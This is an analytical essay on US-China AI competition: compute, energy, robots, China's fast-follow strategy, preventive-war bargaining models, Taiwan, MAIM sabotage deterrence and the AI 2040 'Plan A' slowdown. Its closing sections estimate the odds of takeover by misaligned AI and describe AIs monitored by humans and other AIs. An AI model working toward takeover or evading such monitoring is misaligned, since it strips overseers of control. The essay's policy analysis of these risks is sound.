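In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue that the United States is in at least five AI races with China, including races to integrate AI into the economy and into national security organizations. On most measures that matter for these races, one country is well ahead. The robot figures below come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the rest come from Rhodium.

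| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers it could power in 2030, using American chips | under 140 GW | 280 GW |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| AI data center spending in 2025, relative to China's | 10 | 1 |
| Subscription software companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 2024 | 37 | 0 |
| Monthly users of its most popular AI app, June 2026 | 995 million (ChatGPT) | 324 million (Doubao) |
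| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 45 | 31 |

China's electricity generation grew by almost 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, about as much as Germany generates in a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *China added a Germany-sized electricity grid last year* (2026). That is equivalent to 57 gigawatts of continuous power. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that China accounted for more than half of the world's growth in solar power that year. China also has many coal plants that run less than half the time and could supply new data centers quickly.

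Less efficient chips would use up much of this advantage. Rhodium calculates that Huawei's system built on the Ascend 910C needs 2.5 times as much energy as an Nvidia system for the same computing power. With chips like these, China could power the equivalent of only about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia data centers in 2030. That would still be enough to match total American compute if China had enough of these chips.

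China probably won't match the West's chip output until about 2040, so for most of the 2030s it will have more power than its data centers can use. The United States has more chips than it can power. Rhodium expects slow permits, equipment shortages and long waits for grid connections to hold back American data centers through 2030, but thinks new nuclear and geothermal plants could change this in the 2030s. China's energy advantage will therefore mainly help its factories until it has enough chips, and will matter most to the AGI contest if the American grid is still congested at that point.

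In 2025 Chinese factories installed nine times as many industrial robots as American ones. China has around 2 million in total, about 4.5 times as many as Japan, the next-largest user, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). But China also has so many workers that its robot density, usually measured as robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, is lower. The German trade magazine Computer&Automation reports a density of 166 in China, 446 in Japan and 449 in Germany, with the United States also ahead of China. Rhodium, however, says China is about to become the world leader per capita. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the two sources count Chinese workers differently.

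The IFR expects China's industrial robot market to grow 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Even if 10 percent growth continued, China would have only about 6 million industrial robots by the end of 2032, compared with the 200 million robots in Dean's scenario. Dean's number requires a boom in new kinds of robots, such as humanoids.

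If that boom comes, American companies will initially depend on China. Rhodium cites Morgan Stanley's estimates that Chinese companies make up 63 percent of the humanoid supply chain, and that replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's second-generation Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000.

The United States has far more capital for AI than China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026. By October their capital spending plans came to as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Chinese developers give away many of their best models, so they have less revenue to invest. But most of the American money is private, and investors may not keep providing it for ten years if returns disappoint.

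American software companies can sell AI as an addition to programs that offices around the world already use every day. China has no equivalent, but Rhodium thinks AI could turn this weakness into an opportunity, because companies that can cheaply build their own programs may stop paying for subscriptions, and China has no large software companies to protect.

China's government wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by around the end of the decade. Rhodium considers these targets vague and hard to measure. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in places like factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

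China would find it hard to extend a lead in adoption to office work without more chips. Agents that do long, complicated tasks need a lot of computing power, usually in the cloud, so Rhodium considers the chip shortage a serious obstacle to China's adoption plans as well as to its frontier models. The shortage has less effect on robots and other devices that run small models on their own chips, which is where China is already strongest.

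The chip shortage also affects researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trails the United States in talent because it trails in compute. A lab with few chips runs few experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best ones leave for labs with more chips. If Liang is right, China can't make up for the shortage by training more AI researchers. Its many ordinary engineers are still an advantage for adoption, where they matter most according to Ding's theory.

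### Fast follow, and whether Beijing wants AGI

China's apparent strategy suits these strengths and weaknesses. Scott Alexander describes it in Astral Codex Ten as "fast follow", a plan with three parts:

- China works to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take about ten years.
- In the meantime it accepts models one to two years behind America's, and uses smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the gap from growing to four or five years.
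- It puts its weaker models to work faster, in robots, drones, factories and weapons, so that it gets more out of them than America gets out of better ones.

Alexander bases this account mostly on personal conversations, and it may make Chinese policy look more coherent than it is. The strategy makes sense only if AGI is distant. A country that expected superintelligence in 2028 would not accept being two years behind in 2027. Alexander concludes that Chinese leaders mostly don't believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself, though Liang is an exception.

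Other evidence also suggests that Beijing isn't racing to AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal (Chan 2026). China's current five-year plan directs AI research toward physical uses such as robots.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, takes the opposite view, arguing that the Chinese government pursues frontier breakthroughs and adoption together and treats each as helping the other. It notes that Beijing and several provinces have included AGI in local programs since 2020, and it reads the AI+ plan as setting targets linked to AGI.

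This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and local programs often use it to describe ordinary support for data, models and computing. A country could also meet the AI+ adoption targets without building AGI.

Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than their government. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, reaffirmed the company's commitment to AGI in a July memo to employees, and DeepSeek has the same goal. Rhodium thinks Mythos also made frontier models more urgent for Beijing, because China can't repair flaws that only American AI can find. CNAS describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but doesn't guide the whole field as it does in Silicon Valley, and might never.

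The best reading of the evidence so far seems to be that China is pursuing a fast-follow strategy rather than racing to AGI, but it is doing so partly because it is behind and short of chips. If China has enough chips in the late 2030s and AGI looks close, it could start racing without changing its underlying aims.

### Scenarios for a longer contest

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman describe eight possible futures based on three questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence or plateau, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

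| World | Superintelligence possible | Copying | China racing | What the contest looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race, perhaps with an American Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | The United States alone at the top |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreads quickly |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long race to innovate |
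| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI through the world economy |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | A contest over sales and standards, as with 5G |

Confrontation over AGI disappears in worlds 5 to 8. The two countries still compete for markets and military advantages, but neither can win everything by arriving first. In worlds 2 and 4 the confrontation is only postponed. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in world 2, China would probably start racing "overnight". In worlds 1 and 3 they are already racing.

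A late AGI doesn't fit into just one of these worlds, because progress that levels off can pick up again. The countries might spend ten years in world 7, competing to sell and use AI, and then find that superintelligence is achievable after all. What they did in that decade would determine which world came next. If China had built its own chip industry by then, copying would be easier and world 3 would be more likely than world 1. Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would then be almost useless.

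Rhodium's August 2026 report includes two scenarios for competition in 2035 between China and the G7+, Rhodium's term for the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. In 2026 the G7+ dominates chips, cloud computing and software, while China dominates raw materials and devices and leads in energy. The two sides are about level in AI models.

In the "Winning" scenario, the G7+ countries act together because they fear cyberattacks and Chinese pressure. They keep Chinese equipment out of their critical networks, lower trade barriers among themselves and raise tariffs on China. If China cuts off critical materials, further tariffs take effect automatically. The group becomes a large enough market for its companies to produce on China's scale. China makes more than it can sell at home and depends increasingly on exports, so it eventually negotiates.

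The "Game Over" scenario begins with an overconfident United States pressuring its partners, assuming they will tolerate it, and trading away export controls for raw materials. Other countries try to build their own AI industries, find them too expensive and quietly buy Chinese equipment. Chinese companies sell cheap packages of 6G networks, devices and AI to much of the world, and the data from these systems improves Chinese AI. By 2035 China has a breakthrough comparable to EUV, a few years earlier than most lithography forecasts. The United States turns inward, and several countries speed up nuclear weapons programs because they no longer trust American protection.

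Neither scenario includes a race to AGI, but "Game Over" shows that its absence doesn't guarantee peace. The rivalry moves to trade, minerals and networks, and hackers repeatedly break into critical infrastructure. Both scenarios also leave out the most disruptive possibility, AI that can improve itself, which Rhodium acknowledges could increase the value of America's compute advantage. If such AI appeared in 2033, the better-organized coalition would be better placed to respond, but the size of its combined market would matter much less.

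### Does time favor China?

The argument that a later AGI arrival would favor China rests mainly on chips, where China could approach parity by about 2040. China already has the factories and power plants that the United States would need years to build. But a decade would also give China's economic problems time to get worse.

China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and its workforce is aging quickly. Each year it will have fewer workers to support more retired people. This gives China a strong reason to automate, and Xinhua reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects labor shortages to keep driving demand for robots. But industrial robots can't replace most of the missing workers, many of whom would have worked in services or care. If AGI arrives in 2037 instead of 2028, China will have to manage nine more years of aging without it.

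Debt and slower growth make this harder. China's economy grew about 10 percent a year in the 2000s and now grows at about half that rate. Households, companies and governments together owe around three times what the country produces in a year, and the property slump that began in 2021 has hurt the local governments that depended on selling land. The central government can still afford to subsidize chips, since even large chip subsidies are a small part of its budget. China has more trouble finding buyers for everything its factories produce. Rhodium argues that the more China depends on exports, the more other countries can hurt it by closing their markets.

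America's most valuable long-term advantage may be its allies. It already relies on their factories, machines and memory for its chips, and Japan and South Korea could also supply much of the equipment its power grid needs. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to making everything in the AI supply chain by itself. The G7+ countries together already do this for most of the supply chain, except raw materials, batteries and devices.

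Allies can also stop relying on American AI. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the shutdown affected users everywhere and strengthened calls abroad for AI that Washington can't switch off. A few such incidents might not matter if AGI arrived in 2028, because no ally could build an alternative in time. Over ten years, though, such incidents could lead allies to invest in their own systems or buy Chinese ones.

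A later arrival of AGI therefore favors China in chips but probably not in the economy as a whole. The future of US alliances is harder to predict because it depends so much on what Washington does. If the alliances hold, China will have to catch up with the combined industry of a dozen rich economies while its own workforce shrinks. If they break up, China may have to catch up only with the United States, which makes few advanced chips without its allies.

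## Sabotage, Taiwan and preventive war on a longer clock

By about 2040, China could be making as much AI compute as the West. A government that expects its rival to be much stronger in ten years has a reason to act sooner, by force if necessary. The strength of that reason depends on how quickly power is shifting, so the danger of war changes with when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts.

### Why a declining state might attack

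War destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. His two main answers were that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and that they sometimes can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

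States have the most trouble trusting each other when one is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its strength later in return for peace now, but nobody can enforce the promise, and once it is stronger it will want better terms. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it expects no invasion.

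Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have offered to restrain itself in the Balkans, but Germany and Austria could not have held it to that offer once it grew stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the war, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear did make German leaders more willing to risk war.

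Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which bargaining is sure to fail:

*δ* × *M₁*(next year) − *M₁*(now) > *B* − [*M₁*(now) + *M₂*(now)]

State 1 is rising, state 2 is declining, and they are dividing a yearly flow of benefits such as territory, trade and influence. *B* is the present value of the whole flow, and *M₁* and *M₂* are what each state can expect to get by fighting. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next year. The left side measures how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve in a year, and the right side measures how much the two states together gain by not fighting. If the left side is larger, the rising state can't credibly offer enough to prevent war.

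Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and *δ* is 0.9, which makes *B* equal to 10. A war would destroy 20 percent of this and give the winner the remaining 8. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning today, which will eventually rise to 70 percent. War today is therefore worth 2.4 to the rising state and 5.6 to its rival, and peace saves the 2 that war would destroy. The table compares a shift that takes one year with the first year of a shift spread evenly over ten.

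| | Shift in one year | Shift over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rising state's chance of winning next year | 70% | 34% |
| Value of war to it next year | 5.6 | 2.72 |
| The same, discounted to today | 5.04 | 2.45 |
| Increase over today's 2.4 | 2.64 | 0.05 |
| What peace saves | 2 | 2 |
| Is bargaining sure to fail? | Yes | No |

In the later years of the slow shift, the increase is smaller still. That doesn't guarantee peace, because Powell's condition only identifies cases in which bargaining must fail. But in the slow shift, the rising state can leave its rival no worse off than a war would by giving up about 85 percent of the benefits in the first year and less each year after that. If the whole shift happened in one year, it would have to give up 3.4 years' worth of benefits at once, which it can't do.

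The damage from war matters as much as the speed of the shift. In this example, even the one-year shift no longer meets the condition if war would destroy more than about a quarter of the benefits. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to meet it, even one from certain defeat to certain victory. A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half, so the logic applies better to attacks that the attacker expects to keep limited, such as sabotage of data centers.

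### The United States as the declining power

If AGI comes early, China is usually the state that fears decline. The widening gap in *AI 2027* resembles the one-year shift. The United States could promise to share the gains from superintelligence, but China would then depend on American goodwill.

If China catches up during the 2030s, the United States may be the country that fears decline, and the two may swap many of their roles. An American president would have reason to ask for a pause, and Chinese leaders could answer that they have no reason to stop while they are winning. Chinese companies would have to guard their models against American spies. Washington would also be more tempted to use sabotage, as it does in Dean's slow branch before China blockades Taiwan.

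The danger of a preventive attack may depend on which country fears falling behind. Karl Mueller of RAND notes in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China's leaders may have no interest in stopping American progress. If they are pursuing the fast-follow strategy, an attack might only hinder it. American officials have talked much more about superintelligence and first-mover advantages. If AGI arrives later, the country that fears decline could therefore be the United States, which takes AGI more seriously.

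*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had.

Another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), considers three ways AGI could lead to preventive war. It judges the probability low in absolute terms, but considers a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. That motive fits the United States better than China, because in most of these scenarios the United States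 reaches AGI first, and a slow takeoff would give it time to watch China approach.

But China's gains in chips would probably be spread over some 15 years, so they would be much more like the slow shift in the example. The United States might resent each year's loss without considering any single one worth a war. A late date is more dangerous when combined with a fast takeoff. If the two countries have about the same amount of compute in 2040 and takeoff then lasts six months, neither can know in advance which will come out ahead, and each might fear that the other is about to gain a permanent lead.

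Hidden information would then add to the problem of trust. Fearon describes how Russia entered the 1904 war with Japan almost certain that it could win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but it couldn't correct the Russians' mistake without revealing its plans. An AI project could be in a similar position. It could prove how good its newest model is by showing what it can do, but that might help the rival copy the model or defend against it.

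### Would either country attack to stop AGI?

The RAND study considers four things: the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, says the result depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled". He points out that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, countries that are behind will feel they have time to catch up. Rapid AI self-improvement would have the opposite effect.

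The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* argues instead that fast takeoff would probably make war less likely, because the weaker country could do little to stop the leader. This is only half convincing. China would be weaker in AI, but it would still have missiles, hackers and nuclear weapons. However, if takeoff lasts a few weeks, Beijing may not understand what is happening until it is too late to respond.

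This suggests that the risk may be highest when takeoff lasts a year or two, which is long enough for the other side to notice and plan an attack but too short for bargaining or catching up. A ten-year takeoff would be safer on this account, but a slow branch like Dean's might not be, because its final stage is fast.

Fearon himself, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give any country the power that would justify a preventive war. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. He thinks a perfect missile defense would be even harder, because the other side could add decoys, fly unpredictable routes or smuggle weapons in.

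More time helps the defender, because a country worried about AI-assisted attacks could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, build more mobile launchers, or move its submarines. A colleague of Fearon's suggested that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Countries could do much of this in ten years but none of it during a takeoff of a few months.

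The weakness in this argument is that leaders may act on mistaken beliefs. Mueller warns that a government could attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible. Governments can also fear decline without fearing conquest. Fearon thinks AGI could help one country seize marginal territory from another, and a nuclear arsenal doesn't reliably prevent that.

### Ten years of smaller risks

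A slower contest may be less dangerous in any one year, but it lasts longer, so the total risk of war can be higher. Suppose the chance of war is 2 percent a year. The chance of war within ten years is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, which is higher than the risk from a single crisis with a 10 percent chance of war. The two risks would be equal if the yearly chance were about 1 percent.

These numbers are made up, and the comparison changes with small changes in the assumptions:

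| Path | Total chance of war |
|---|---|
| One crisis at 10% | 10% |
| Ten years at 1% | 10% |
| Ten years, starting at 2% and falling by a fifth each year | 9% |
| Ten years at 2% | 18% |
| Ten years at 2%, then one crisis at 10% | 26% |

The last row is the most worrying because a late AGI may only postpone the crisis in *AI 2027*, so that the two countries run the risks of a long rivalry and then those of a fast takeoff as well. But the first row understates the risk of an early crisis by assuming that the rivalry ends with it. If the United States and China get through a crisis in 2028 and remain rivals, they still face the risks of the 2030s. Some of the yearly risk is also unrelated to AGI, because the two countries could go to war over Taiwan in any case.

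Whether the yearly risk falls with time depends partly on how much the rivals learn about each other. Sarah Kreps, who assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, argues that the uncertain period before it arrives is the most dangerous. Governments can't easily see the data, code and private computing clusters behind a rival's AI, whereas they can count its missiles. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks a faster and more open path to AGI would leave less room for miscalculation.

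Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is itself the danger, because competition pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps makes a better case for openness than for speed. If both governments could follow each other's progress, a slow contest would also be much less ambiguous. The Cold War grew less dangerous in some respects after 1962 without ending quickly, so a falling risk like the one in the table is possible but not guaranteed.

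A long rivalry is also expensive. Powell describes a second route to war that doesn't require a shift in the balance of power. Deterring an enemy forever may cost more than trying to get rid of it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

The simplest version of Powell's model assumes very patient states and no advantage in attacking first. At least one state then prefers war if war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on deterring each other. If the United States and China spent 5 percent, war would have to destroy less than 5 percent. An open war between nuclear powers would not plausibly destroy so little. Expensive security better explains why a government might tire of guarding its data centers and attack the other side's than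 why it would start an open war.

### Taiwan's changing role

In the early stories, TSMC's factories make Taiwan a source of power for whoever controls it. Powell counts disputes over such territory among his commitment problems, and gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples. A state may refuse even a limited concession if giving up the territory would leave it too weak to resist the next demand. In one version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of the benefits, bargaining is sure to fail only if control of the territory changes the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

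Taiwan's chip plants may come close to that threshold if AGI is two years away and whoever has the most chips will win. They are less likely to do so in the 2030s, when both countries should have more plants of their own. TSMC's first plant in Arizona started making 4-nanometer chips at the end of 2024. In 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion and said that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips, which would still leave most of that capacity in Taiwan. When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona in October 2025, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

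China is also becoming less dependent on Taiwan as Huawei moves from TSMC to SMIC, partly because American rules leave it little choice. But China still uses many AI chips that TSMC made for Nvidia, and its companies need Taiwanese chips for phones, computers and other products.

A simple calculation shows how an attack that stopped Taiwan's production could affect the AI contest. It starts with Nvidia's current 26-fold lead over Huawei in yearly output and assumes Huawei gains 25 percent a year. The Taiwanese shares below are also assumptions.

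| Year | Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's | Share made in Taiwan | Ratio without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26 | 80% | 5.2 |
| 2035 | 3.5 | 60% | 1.4 |
| 2041 | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |

An attack on Taiwan in 2026 would cut off most of the United States' new chips, but the US would still make far more than China. In 2035, an attack would nearly eliminate the US lead, and by 2041 the US would no longer have one. In each case, the effect would be gradual because both countries would keep the chips they already had. A country planning to win a takeoff of a few months by attacking Taiwan would therefore have to attack well before the takeoff began.

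Analysts disagree about the overall effect on the risk of invasion because they disagree about what has kept the peace. In 2001 the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". On this view, China won't invade because it would lose chips that its own economy needs, and the United States would defend Taiwan partly to protect its supply. If so, each new plant in Arizona or Shanghai weakens the shield. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that the United States make chips at home to avoid the risks in Taiwan.

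The opposite argument is that Taiwan's chips give China a reason to attack, because if China can't buy them, it gains by cutting off America's supply too. This motive weakens as production moves elsewhere. Beijing also has a reason to wait if it expects to be stronger later.

Both arguments can be right. If Washington cares less about Taiwan, a Chinese invasion could become more likely while a war between the United States and China becomes less likely. China has also claimed Taiwan since 1949, long before chips became part of the dispute, and its leaders would still want the island if every advanced chip plant moved to Arizona. A later AGI therefore makes a crisis over Taiwan's chips less likely, but it is weak evidence that Taiwan will be safer.

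AGI could also change the fighting. Fearon writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to missiles, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favor the defense overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. Having time to spread out missile launchers and adapt before an attack would help.

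### Deterrence by sabotage over many years

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, starting with covert operations against training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centers.

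Hendrycks and colleagues believe this is already the situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

MAIM suits a short contest with a few enormous projects, where a rival can see one unusually large training run, decide that it is the bid for dominance and threaten to stop it. If progress is gradual and each model is only slightly better than the last, no single run stands out in this way. A government that sets its threshold low will then be threatening war over ordinary products, and one that sets it high may wait too long. Mueller describes a related problem with red lines in general: an opponent can safely go right up to them.

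The threat also depends on what each government notices and believes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely, helped by skilled spies and weak security at American companies, but also says that more of China's influential figures seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A longer timeline gives them more chances to change their minds and more false alarms to learn from.

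Dispersal is a bigger problem for an attacker. The RAND study on preventive attack, as Clark quotes it, recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Mueller already doubts that a few limited strikes could cripple the American AI industry. After ten more years of construction, an attacker might have to hit dozens of sites in several countries, plus the power plants and chip factories that could replace what it destroyed. An attack on that scale would be hard to distinguish from the start of a general war.

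Covert sabotage avoids some of this, but it has to keep working. If sabotage slowed Chinese progress by 40 percent for ten years, rather than for a few months as in *AI 2027*, China would still make six years' worth of progress. Few intelligence services could keep it up for that long, because each operation teaches the victim something about its own weaknesses. The victim might have trouble proving who was responsible, which would make threats of retaliation less effective and encourage both sides to attempt more sabotage.

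The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter the country that is behind from sabotage. Mueller compares its position to that of a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If both countries damage each other's AI projects equally, the leader has more to lose. If China were ahead, the United States would be the one willing to make that trade, and China would have to threaten something worse than sabotage to deter it.

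Other proposals are meant to make attacks pointless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to MAIM in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for new AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. They don't offer this as a way to win or slow the race.

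Data centers that can survive an attack give a rival less reason to attempt one, but they also undermine MAIM by removing the threat that is supposed to stop a bid for dominance. If AGI arrived in 2027, there would be little time to harden data centers, so both countries might be vulnerable even if they didn't want to be. By the late 2030s, they would be that vulnerable only by choice, for instance if they had agreed to put data centers where the other side could destroy them.

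## Delay by agreement: AI 2040 and the politics of a longer path

By the late 2030s, the United States and China will probably know how to protect their data centers from each other, but *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that they agree not to protect them. In its main scenario, Plan A, the technology is almost ready by 2030, but the two countries agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

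The six authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dean, and Thomas Larsen had the final say on the text. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of". They call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though they do mean to predict what would happen if governments adopted it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed.

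### Plan A, year by year

In the story, as Hamamoto summarizes it in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centers under construction cost twice as much as the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Chinese leaders are worried about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI, and about what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for it.

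The first year's rules are crude because they have to be easy to check. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them. Chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales so that analysts can compare the two lists. Each country also sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year the accounting covers every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators can't trace about 1 percent of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners scrapped them. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty for the rest.

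All new training stops during this period. Companies can still run their existing models, but each country installs devices in the other's data centers to verify that nobody is training new ones. By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined the agreement.

Research restarts in 2030. Companies must publish almost everything about how they train their models, though their customers' conversations stay private. With the best methods public and progress slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the American leaders. Alexander describes a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise at the same time. They also divide the world's compute and robots, with 35 percent going to the United States, 20 percent to China and 45 percent to everyone else.

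In AI 2040, the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a new race would be extremely fast if the deal collapsed. To prevent one, each country has built its new data centers where its rival could easily reach them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal fails, the United States and Canada will try to seize the Chinese data centers, and China will destroy them first. In Mongolia, China will try to seize the American data centers, and the United States will destroy them first. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the sabotage threats of Hendrycks and colleagues, but neither country has to bomb the other's territory.

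In 2035 AI matches the top human experts in every field, and both governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. For the next five years huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centers, watched by people and by AIs from other companies. In 2040 regulators decide that the AIs are trustworthy enough to move on to superintelligence.

This is a slowdown only compared with the alternative, and the American economy still grows by about 50 percent in 2032. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto cites, doubts that any realistic scenario could include such growth. He may well be right, but the case for a deal doesn't depend on growth that fast. If AI changed the economy more slowly, governments would have less wealth to share but also less disruption to manage.

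### The other plans and the authors' odds

*AI 2040* also sketches what happens if the president makes a different choice in 2029. Hamamoto reports estimates from a supplement by Lifland, who measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to AI that could take over the world. The middle columns show Lifland's medians, and the last column shows the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What the United States does | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
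|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Buys some time through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
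| S | Seeks a worldwide halt | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

All five consider Plan D the most likely, and its ending is much like the race ending of *AI 2027*. In Plan C, Washington wants a deal but won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, so the talks fail and the pause lasts only months. In Plan B, hacking escalates to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to AIs and moving toward war.

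Under Plan S, governments stop frontier development and ban research into better algorithms, while people keep using existing models. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A because it predicts that a halt would break down within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume with less progress on safety.

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The team has also given an estimate of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it, and soon after publication Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast why he had already changed his estimate. The comparison also favors Plan A because the team worked out its own plan in far more detail than the rival plans. In a follow-up post, *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asks for competing plans written at the same depth, because a plan that nobody has worked through may contain hidden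 contradictions.

### Could a secret project win?

A slowdown is useless to either government if the other can build superintelligence in secret. Suppose China hides 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The leading company in *AI 2027* had 15 to 20 percent of world compute. The same share in 2029 would be 30 to 40 million H100-equivalents, or 60 to 80 times as much as the secret project.

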